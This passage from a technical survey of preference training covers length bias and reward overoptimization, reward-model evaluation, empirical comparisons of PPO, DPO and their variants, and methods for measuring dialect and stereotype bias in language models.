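A preference for long answers is a well-documented fault of this kind. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (questions that need long answers), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the PPO model with the supervised model within each group. They then repeated PPO, replacing the reward model with a formula that gave the most reward to answers close to a target length. A panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models compared both kinds of PPO model with the supervised model.

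| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2 per cent figure is the most striking but also the least certain, because few of the PPO model's answers to WebGPT questions were as short as the supervised model's. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers to about 120 tokens, the figure rose to 15 per cent, so most of the gain still came from writing more.

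The win rates are harder to interpret. The judges did not just choose the longer answer. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the supervised model, and these averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time. Answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training for length under a KL penalty led the model to write more descriptive answers. Training on a reward model learned from human choices did no better than training on this formula, which ignored content. A win rate over the supervised model is therefore poor evidence that the policy learned anything specific from the reward model.

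Length-controlled evaluation tries to remove this effect. One method is to compare only answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did. Another keeps all the comparisons and adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A's answer wins) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + γ × difference in length ).

Fitting the models' strengths s and the length effect γ together lets us estimate how often A would win if both answers were equally long. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, makes a similar adjustment, called style control, for length and formatting.

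*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The largest reward model also produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark, after style control.

The length adjustment can remove too much, since some answers are longer because they contain more information. It is safest to report the raw result, the adjusted result and the average lengths together. A gain that appears only in the raw result may come entirely from longer answers.

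### Language-model judges and people

Drift from the reference model can also make a training reward misleading. Wu and colleagues compared every pair among a supervised model and models trained with PPO, P3O and online DPO, using both the training reward and GPT-4 as judges. The two sets of win rates were highly correlated, but Wu and colleagues concluded that the reward win rates had to be adjusted for KL to match GPT-4's. For example, online DPO and P3O nearly tied on reward, but GPT-4 preferred P3O, which had drifted less.

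Overoptimization would produce this pattern, since more of the training reward is spurious at a higher KL. Wu and colleagues made overoptimization more likely by taking the checkpoint with the highest reward from each method. When two models tie on training reward and no other scorer is available, the one with the lower KL is the safer choice.

GPT-4's judgements only approximate human preference. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared judges and reward models with 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o agreed with about 67 per cent of individual votes, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the reward model Athene-RM-70B did nearly as well. But a ranking of the 20 language models in the data based on GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of up to 0.96 with the human ranking.

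A judge can therefore be unreliable on single answers and still be useful on average. But those 20 models ranged from small open models to the best commercial systems of the time. Two versions of one model, before and after preference training, are usually much closer in quality, so a small bias in the judge can determine which one scores higher.

Human votes are the most direct evidence of what people like. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because voters don't always notice mistakes, and a pleasant style can win votes for a worse answer.

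### Does a benchmark score identify a good reward model?

Researchers often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, which is how often it scores the better answer higher. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between this accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap depends on how the reward model is used. Most prompts in the benchmark come with one good answer and three bad ones. The paper first tested best-of-n, with 113 reward models each choosing among 16 answers from the same language model. Benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills.

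They then used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO. The supervised model they started from averaged 54.1 on nine skill tests, and a DPO version of it averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 brought PPO to about the same level as DPO, so a better benchmark score made little difference within that range. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models were built from a different model than the policy was, or were trained on different prompts. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for the Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same pretrained Llama model.

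Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare models trained with different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a copy of the Llama model on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on these models and a few baselines. Five of the nine trained models scored higher than the original Llama model, and four scored slightly lower. The best led the original by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of votes against it.

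A reward model's accuracy on the separate set of human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.80, when only the model's weaker categories were counted, possibly because training exploits any weak spot. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. With only nine models, these figures are imprecise, and the 95 per cent interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true value is probably lower than 0.77, because this was among the highest of many correlations calculated.

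The nine included ArmoRM and OffsetBias, the two scorers in the dialect study by Barnhart and colleagues. The model produced with ArmoRM scored 1189 and the one produced with OffsetBias scored 1200, compared with 1178 for the original, though ArmoRM's lead was within the margin of error. These results modestly support using both as scorers.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward model gives the polite answer about the flatmate 2.0 and the rude one 0.5, while another gives them 1.01 and 1.00. Both rank the answers correctly, but the size of RLOO's updates depends on the gap between the scores, so the second reward model would barely change the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training must be slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the policy's likely answers. Its lower bound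 on the time needed for a given gain grows as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times as long.

To test this, they treated ArmoRM as the true reward and built a reward model that ranked every answer exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. Across the reward models in this experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward model, and accuracy still mattered, since a measure that combined it with variance had a correlation of 0.94.

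High variance can also speed up training in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in training reward, but not the highest true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between starting policies.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds that some mistakes do no harm. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores both below the policy's current average, training will usually make the bad answer less likely anyway. A mistake can even help, because scoring a common but mediocre answer too low can stop the policy from settling on it before it finds a better one. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and compared several measures of accuracy. Measures that ignored the harmless mistakes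 usually predicted the true gain better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

These findings are consistent because selection and training require different things from a reward model. Best-of-n selection requires it to correctly rank a few answers from an unchanged model, which is almost exactly what accuracy measures. In training, the policy changes in response to the scores. The reward model must therefore separate the policy's current answers clearly enough for the policy to improve, and must remain accurate as those answers become less like those it was trained on. A benchmark with fixed answers tests neither property. A very low benchmark score is still a warning sign, but a high one does not guarantee that training will produce a good policy.

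Scoring a finished model resembles selection more than training, because the scores don't change the answers. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to choosing a held-out scorer, as long as the trained model's answers resemble those in the benchmark. For scoring, though, it is probably better to use a reward model whose origin differs from the policy's. One with the same origin may work better for training, but its scores are a less independent check on the policy.

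### A rule for choosing scorers

Claims that preference training improved a model should be based on at least two scorers, at least one of which is independent of training. An independent scorer is one that did not supply the reward, label the preference pairs or help choose the final checkpoint. Ideally, it was also trained on different data and from a different base model. For DPO on human-labelled pairs, most public reward models are independent in the basic sense, unless they were trained on the same pairs.

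| Training reward | Independent scorer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Real improvement, or a fault that both scorers share, such as a taste for length |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | Overoptimization, or a gain specific to the training reward model |
| Stays flat | Rises | Chance, or a change that the training reward does not measure |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | Little effect from training, or too few prompts to detect one |

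When the scorers disagree, the researcher should not average their scores, because they are in different units. The researcher should first compare answers of similar length and, if the run saved earlier checkpoints, check whether the independent score peaked before the end. If the scorers still disagree, the researcher can conclude only that training raised one score and that the evidence for better answers is mixed. In a study of bias, the researcher then can't claim that bias persisted through a successful round of preference training.

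Enough human votes can settle the question. With 400 votes, a win rate near one half has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish 55 per cent from a tie. The best model in Frick and colleagues' experiment had an advantage of about that size.

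## Does RLHF or DPO reach higher reward?

Most direct comparisons since 2024 put well-tuned PPO somewhat ahead of DPO trained once on a fixed dataset. The lead is often small, and it shrinks when DPO also trains on fresh answers from the current model. In the first published comparison, DPO was ahead.

### The experiment in the DPO paper

In their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues could compare the methods by true reward, which was the score from a public sentiment classifier. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb reviews, had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and used the classifier to pick the more positive text in each of the six possible pairs per prompt. This produced about 150,000 comparisons.

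They then did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and some simpler methods, varying how far the runs could drift from the reference model. PPO used target KL divergences between 3 and 12, and DPO used betas between 0.05 and 5. Every 100 steps, they measured true reward and KL divergence on test prompts. DPO gained more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model.

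That last result points to a problem with the PPO runs. At a given KL divergence, the policy with the most true reward is the reference model reweighted by the true reward, and that policy is the optimum of PPO's objective when it uses the classifier's scores. Since DPO scored higher, PPO must have stopped short of its optimum, even though the researchers had tuned it and normalised its rewards. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise with the tools of 2023, but weak evidence about how much reward PPO can reach.

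The task also suited DPO. The fine-tuned model had written both answers in every pair, so the data closely matched what the model would write at the start of training. The labels contained no mistakes because the same classifier chose the winners and defined success. Human preference datasets often contain answers from other models, and people disagree about many of the labels.

The paper's larger tests lacked a strong PPO baseline. For dialogue, the researchers tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. For Reddit summaries, they had a working PPO model, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. PPO was also more sensitive to temperature, and its win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model at high temperatures.

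### Comparisons with a stronger PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, put more work into PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. They also tested iterative DPO, a form of online DPO. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs with the latest model as its reference.

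| Method | Held-out reward | GPT-4 verdicts against the supervised model (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 / 31 / 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 / 33 / 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 / 29 / 13 |

PPO gained more than twice as much held-out reward as DPO, and iterative DPO closed nearly two thirds of the gap. When GPT-4 compared PPO's answers with DPO's, PPO won 42 per cent of the time, lost 30 per cent and tied the rest. However, the reported results don't include KL divergences, and the PPO runs gradually moved the reference model towards the current policy. This loosens the KL penalty, so some of PPO's lead may come from drifting further from the starting model.

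The differences were larger in programming, where test cases supplied the reward instead of a learned scorer. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, the supervised 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2 per cent with ten attempts per problem. PPO raised this to 22.4 per cent, while iterative DPO reached only 3.2 per cent. Ordinary DPO solved nothing and often wrote meaningless code. A score of zero suggests a failed run more than a typical result. But iterative DPO also fell below the supervised model at all three model sizes on APPS, another programming benchmark, so DPO's poor results were not confined to one run.

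*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PPO's advantage holds across datasets. Both methods started from Tülu 2 13B, an open supervised model, and used the same preference data. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on them. The outcome was the average score on 11 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, coding and safety, so it measures quality rather than reward. The supervised model scored 56.8.

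| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where it scored 12 points higher. On each of the other datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

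Data affected scores far more than the training method did. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Comparing PPO and DPO on different data would therefore reveal little about the methods. The choice of reward model can also eliminate PPO's lead, as it did in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

### Why fresh answers help

If the policy starts to produce a new kind of answer during PPO training, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it immediately. DPO computes its loss only on the stored answers, so it cannot directly correct a drift towards other answers.

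Xu and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beat B. If the policy gives A with probability a and B with probability b, the DPO loss is

log( 1 + (b/a)^β ).

The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero, for any value of a. A policy that gives A 10 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent of the time therefore minimises the DPO loss, although nobody has judged C. PPO can't reach this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the example is exaggerated. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained small networks on eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although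 the data did not cover that answer.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the reference model's answers represent those that the trained policy might give. They measure it by the largest value of the ratio

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x).

Let C be this largest ratio. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's answers, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable value of the RLHF objective by at most a constant times C√ε.

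The bound for DPO counts every possible policy towards C. The bound for RLHF counts only policies near the reference model, because the penalty keeps the KL divergence below 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. Suppose the reference model gives some terrible answer once in a million times. A policy that always gave this answer would have a ratio of a million and a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If R is 1 and β is 0.2, RLHF keeps the KL divergence below 10, so this policy counts towards C for DPO but not for RLHF.

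RLHF's bound is therefore never worse than DPO's and can be much better. These are worst-case guarantees, and the two methods may differ much less in typical runs. Song and colleagues also prove that when coverage fails completely, a DPO policy can fit the reward well on the reference model's answers and still score arbitrarily badly on the RLHF objective.

Song and colleagues' remedy is HyPO, a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on newly generated answers, which need no labels or reward model. They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with three random seeds per method.

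| Model | Method | Reward | KL divergence | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 0.16 | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 0.37 | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 2.43 | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 2.51 | 49.0 | 50.5% |

For the smaller model, HyPO gained more reward with much less drift. For the larger one, the difference in reward was smaller than the variation between seeds, but KL divergence was 20 lower and the win rate was 6 points higher. Fresh answers can therefore help even when nobody scores them, because they make the KL penalty apply to what the model now writes. Song and colleagues note that HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results on the same task. They also cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, which tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that sampling from the current policy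 was indispensable.

A mismatch between the starting model and the preference data also hurts DPO. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model, fine-tuned on the general instruction dataset Alpaca, gave safe answers 41.6 per cent of the time, and DPO raised this to only 55.4 per cent. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF, DPO reached 71.8 per cent. Four rounds of iterative DPO with fresh data reached 99.9 per cent, about the same as PPO's 99.5 per cent, but PPO's answers still scored much higher for helpfulness on a held-out model.

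### What theory predicts about the winner

Apart from coverage, RLHF and DPO can also reach different results when their networks can't represent the right answer, because their shared optimum depends on that ability. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

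| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Tie | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, RLHF loses information while training the reward model and then optimises a distorted score. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it can still find the optimal policy. This situation is realistic, since InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

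When only the policy is too limited, RLHF has the advantage. RLHF learns the true reward and then searches for the best policy available. DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best fits the recorded comparisons, which may not be the policy with the highest reward. Shi and colleagues show that fresh samples do not always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed for online DPO.

If the available policies and reward models are both too limited, the result depends on which set distorts the reward less. In the special case where every policy's implicit reward matches an available reward model and vice versa, ordinary DPO and RLHF reach the same reward, and online DPO can reach a higher one.

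A second part of the analysis assumes limited data. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of an answer's d features, and there are n comparisons to learn from. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model fitted to use few features has an error of roughly (k log d)/n. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are 10,000 and about 92, so RLHF would need around a hundred times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants. DPO can't take advantage of the reward's simplicity in this case because its training distorts the reward's structure.

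The factor of a hundred depends on an artificial task and on a reward model built, unlike ordinary ones, to find sparse solutions. The direction of the difference is still informative, because RLHF has the advantage when data is scarce even if both networks are large enough. The table is harder to apply to a real model, since nobody knows the true reward or whether a given network could represent it.

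### Do newer variants of DPO gain more?

DPO has many successors, and their papers usually report an improvement over it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight direct alignment methods, including DPO, under the same conditions and starting from the same supervised model. For nearly all the methods, they searched over at least six values of beta and several learning rates, then compared the best settings. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark with a language-model judge.

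| Method | Type of loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% |

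The methods were nearly indistinguishable on the 3B model, but on the 8B model all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the chosen answer's score and the rejected answer's score, while a pointwise loss pushes the first score up and the second down separately. Only one of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four would give so large a difference (p = 0.014). The pattern also appeared with Mistral 7B and in mathematics with Qwen 2.5 14B, where a computer could check the answers, so no judge was needed.

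The ranking within the pairwise group means little. ORPO had the highest single score, but its three best settings averaged 25.7 per cent, the lowest such average of the four methods. Its lead over DPO therefore depends on finding the right setting.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to how they handle the arbitrary constant that a reward can contain for each prompt. A pairwise loss ignores this constant, whereas a model trained with a pointwise loss uses some of its capacity to correct the average score for each prompt instead of ranking the difficult pairs. If this account is right, the difference should vanish when the model has capacity to spare or too little to learn the difficult pairs anyway. They found this pattern in small artificial networks. Their summarisation results also fit it, since the task was easy and all eight methods won between 87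 and 93 per cent of comparisons.

The study also shows how much a method's results can depend on the training recipe. In its original one-stage form, ORPO won 14.8 per cent of comparisons on the 8B model. With a separate supervised stage followed by ORPO's preference term alone, it won 24.1 per cent, about the same as DPO's 23.4 in that setup. Tuning a newly added beta parameter raised ORPO's score by another 3.5 points in the main experiment. The one-stage recipe may partly explain why ORPO gained no reward in the dialect study by Barnhart and colleagues.

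All eight methods here used fixed data, so these results can't settle how any of them would compare with PPO.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta each. As a proxy for true quality, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

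As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. Many of the runs with a loose penalty peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula.

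The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, and IPO was the least prone to overoptimization. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A length penalty changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline, so longer answers can't be the whole cause.

A DPO model may be worse at the end of an epoch than it was at an earlier checkpoint, and a PPO run can also pass its peak. A comparison of final checkpoints may therefore reflect how well each researcher chose when to stop training more than what the methods can achieve.

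### Why DPO's training log does not answer the question

DPO software usually records the implicit reward of the chosen and rejected answers, the margin between them, and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The margin nearly always grows, but it is calculated on answers already in the dataset, so its growth doesn't show a gain in sampled reward, which depends on what the model writes.

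The margin can grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers in a pair start with a log-probability of −60. After training, the chosen answer is at −65 and the rejected one at −80. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is

0.1 × ( (−5) − (−20) ) = 1.5,

up from zero at the start. Yet the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer than before. The lost probability has gone to other texts, and the log contains no information about which ones.

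A fall of this kind is normal. Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio of the chosen answers is then roughly

average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = −KL(π₀ ‖ π).

This is the negative of a KL divergence, with the two models in reverse order from the usual penalty. It starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away, so any substantial training will lower the average implicit reward of the preferred answers. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate at first improved as this quantity fell and later declined, so a falling value alone doesn't show whether the policy is getting better or worse.

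Whether the model improves depends on where the probability goes. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, it goes to a better answer. Suppose a model can answer the question about the flatmate politely, bluntly or rudely, each with a probability of one third, and a single parameter controls how polite it is. The data contains only comparisons in which the blunt answer beat the rude one. Training raises the parameter to separate blunt from rude, and the probabilities might become 67 per cent for polite, 24 for blunt and 9 for rude. Both answers in the data have become less likely, but the model has improved because the polite answer, which the data never contained, has become more likely. If the answers didn't share a feature like politeness, the probability could just as easily have gone to something worse.

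The other figures in the log predict the win rate no better. Across the DPO and SLiC runs, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the win rate and the accuracy of the implicit reward. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was an equally poor predictor of the win rate.

### Which method gains more, and when

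**Data.** DPO should come closest to PPO when the preference pairs resemble the starting model's own answers. If the pairs came from other models, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers is an easy first remedy, and labelling fresh answers is a better one. Cleaning the pairs can also help. Xu and colleagues raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8 to 80.8 per cent by removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe. But when they also removed pairs in which both were safe, helpfulness fell sharply.

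PPO's results depend heavily on its settings for some tasks and hardly at all for others. In dialogue, Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO scored 0.706 on held-out reward, well above DPO, and three improvements added only 0.012. On introductory APPS problems, that version lowered the supervised model's success rate from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Normalising the estimates of how much better each answer was than expected brought the rate back to 38.1 per cent, and larger batches and a slowly updated reference model then raised it to 44.4. A poor PPO score in programming may therefore reflect a batch that was too small. DPO has fewer settings, but its best beta ranged from 0.003 to 0.05 across Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama experiments, so a default value can put DPO at a disadvantage too.

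DPO takes less compute than PPO, mainly because it doesn't generate answers during training, which is usually the slow part. A team with limited compute may get more from several DPO runs with different settings and data than from one PPO run. Ivison and colleagues found that increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's benchmark average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although the score on one mathematics test rose by 5 points. HyPO needs more compute than DPO but less than PPO, because it has to sample answers but doesn't have to score them.

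Comparing PPO and DPO using PPO's own reward model is unfair, because PPO was trained to maximize that model's score and DPO was not. Online DPO has the same advantage as PPO if that reward model labelled its pairs. A fair comparison needs a scorer independent of both runs.

Developers can also combine the methods, using DPO for general preferences and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. Many teams now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the reinforcement learning. Like RLOO, GRPO compares several fresh answers to the same prompt and needs no critic. The coverage argument should also apply to GRPO, because it trains on the current model's own outputs, but the experiments above did not compare it with DPO.

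## How is bias in a language model measured?

Researchers measure bias using the probabilities a language model gives to words, the answers it generates, or the scores a reward model gives to texts. Suppose someone asks the question about the flatmate in African American English (AAE). A researcher can check how likely the language model is to continue a description of the writer with the word "lazy", or compare the model's advice with the advice it gives someone who asks in Standard American English (SAE). The researcher can also use a reward model to score a respectful and a condescending reply, to see which one training would encourage.

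These tests can disagree. If dialect doubles the probability of "lazy" from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, almost no answer will contain the word, and a reply about washing-up need not describe the writer. The advice could also be more curt for AAE speakers while the probabilities of the chosen trait words stay the same. A reward model rates texts it did not write, so giving a condescending reply a higher score has little effect on a policy that never produces one.

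Whether a bias test puts the model in a situation that resembles real use matters more than whether it reads probabilities or samples text. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) points out that counting how often a model writes a word over many samples eventually gives the same figure as reading its probability.

### Matched-guise probing

In sociolinguistics, a matched-guise experiment has people listen to the same message in two accents or dialects and then judge the speakers. Because the content is the same, different judgements point to attitudes towards the speakers' groups. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. For example, one tweet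 begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt that doesn't mention race, such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word.

For an adjective x, the association score is the average over all pairs of

log( P(x after the AAE version) / P(x after the SAE version) ).

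A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. Here is the calculation for "lazy" with three pairs and invented probabilities.

| Pair | After AAE | After SAE | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.020 | −0.69 |

The average is 0.37. Since e^0.37 is about 1.44, "lazy" is typically 44 per cent more likely after the AAE version.

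This is the matched setting. In the unmatched setting, Hofmann and colleagues used 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. This gives up some control for realism, because people who write in different dialects often write about different topics too. An employer who screened applicants' posts with a language model would feed it texts of this kind. Without pairs, the score has to be the log ratio of two averages:

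log( average P(x after AAE) / average P(x after SAE) ).

This formula gives −0.18 instead of 0.37 for the six probabilities in the table. The sign changes because the third row has the largest probabilities and so dominates both averages. A gap between matched and unmatched results can therefore come from the formula as well as from the content of the tweets.

Both settings measure covert bias, which dialect triggers without any mention of race. To measure overt bias, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with the labels "Black" and "White". In all five model families they tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the covert associations were more negative than the overt ones. They also tried Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not explain the results.

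### Adding favourability and job prestige

An association score shows which adjectives a model associates with a dialect, but not whether they are favourable. The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies published between 1933 and 1969 in which students chose the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. A 2012 follow-up supplied favourability ratings from −2 to 2, with "cruel" at −1.81 and "brilliant" at 1.86. Hofmann and colleagues took the five adjectives with the highest scores for AAE and averaged their ratings, giving more weight to stronger associations.

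The researchers also replaced the adjectives with occupations and compared the scores with prestige ratings from 1 to 9 from a US survey. Occupations with a stronger link to African American English tended to have lower prestige, although the association accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in prestige.

An average of the top five adjectives ignores the rest of the list. Barnhart and colleagues instead plotted every trait's association score against its favourability and fitted a curve. By their standard, an unbiased model would give a flat line at zero. For Llama 3 8B the curve was U-shaped, with the most and least favourable traits associated with AAE and neutral traits with SAE. A top-five average for such a model could be favourable or unfavourable, depending on which end of the curve was slightly higher.

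Hofmann and colleagues also ran hypothetical trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7 per cent of cases with AAE tweets and 62.1 per cent with SAE tweets. The researchers still derived these verdicts from word probabilities, not from judgements the models wrote. They compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting for how likely each word was without the tweet, and counted the higher one as the decision.

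### Turning stereotype tests into pairs

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) converted two older tests, StereoSet and WinoGender, into pairs of texts that a reward model can score.

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) built *StereoSet* by asking crowdworkers in the United States to write a sentence about a member of a group and three ways to continue it: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and something unrelated. Five other workers then classified the continuations, and an item stayed in the dataset if at least three of them agreed on the labels. In one item, the first sentence introduces a professor who is a Hispanic man. The stereotype is that he came to the country illegally, the anti-stereotype is that he is a legal citizen, and the unrelated sentence is about a bruised knee.

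Ghazaryan and Dönmez presented the first sentence as the user's message and the continuations as possible replies. Each of the 2,123 items gave two pairs of replies. One compared the stereotype with the anti-stereotype, and the other compared the stereotype with the unrelated sentence to check for relevance. A reward model that often scores the unrelated sentence higher may be avoiding stereotypes, but it is also rewarding replies that make no sense.

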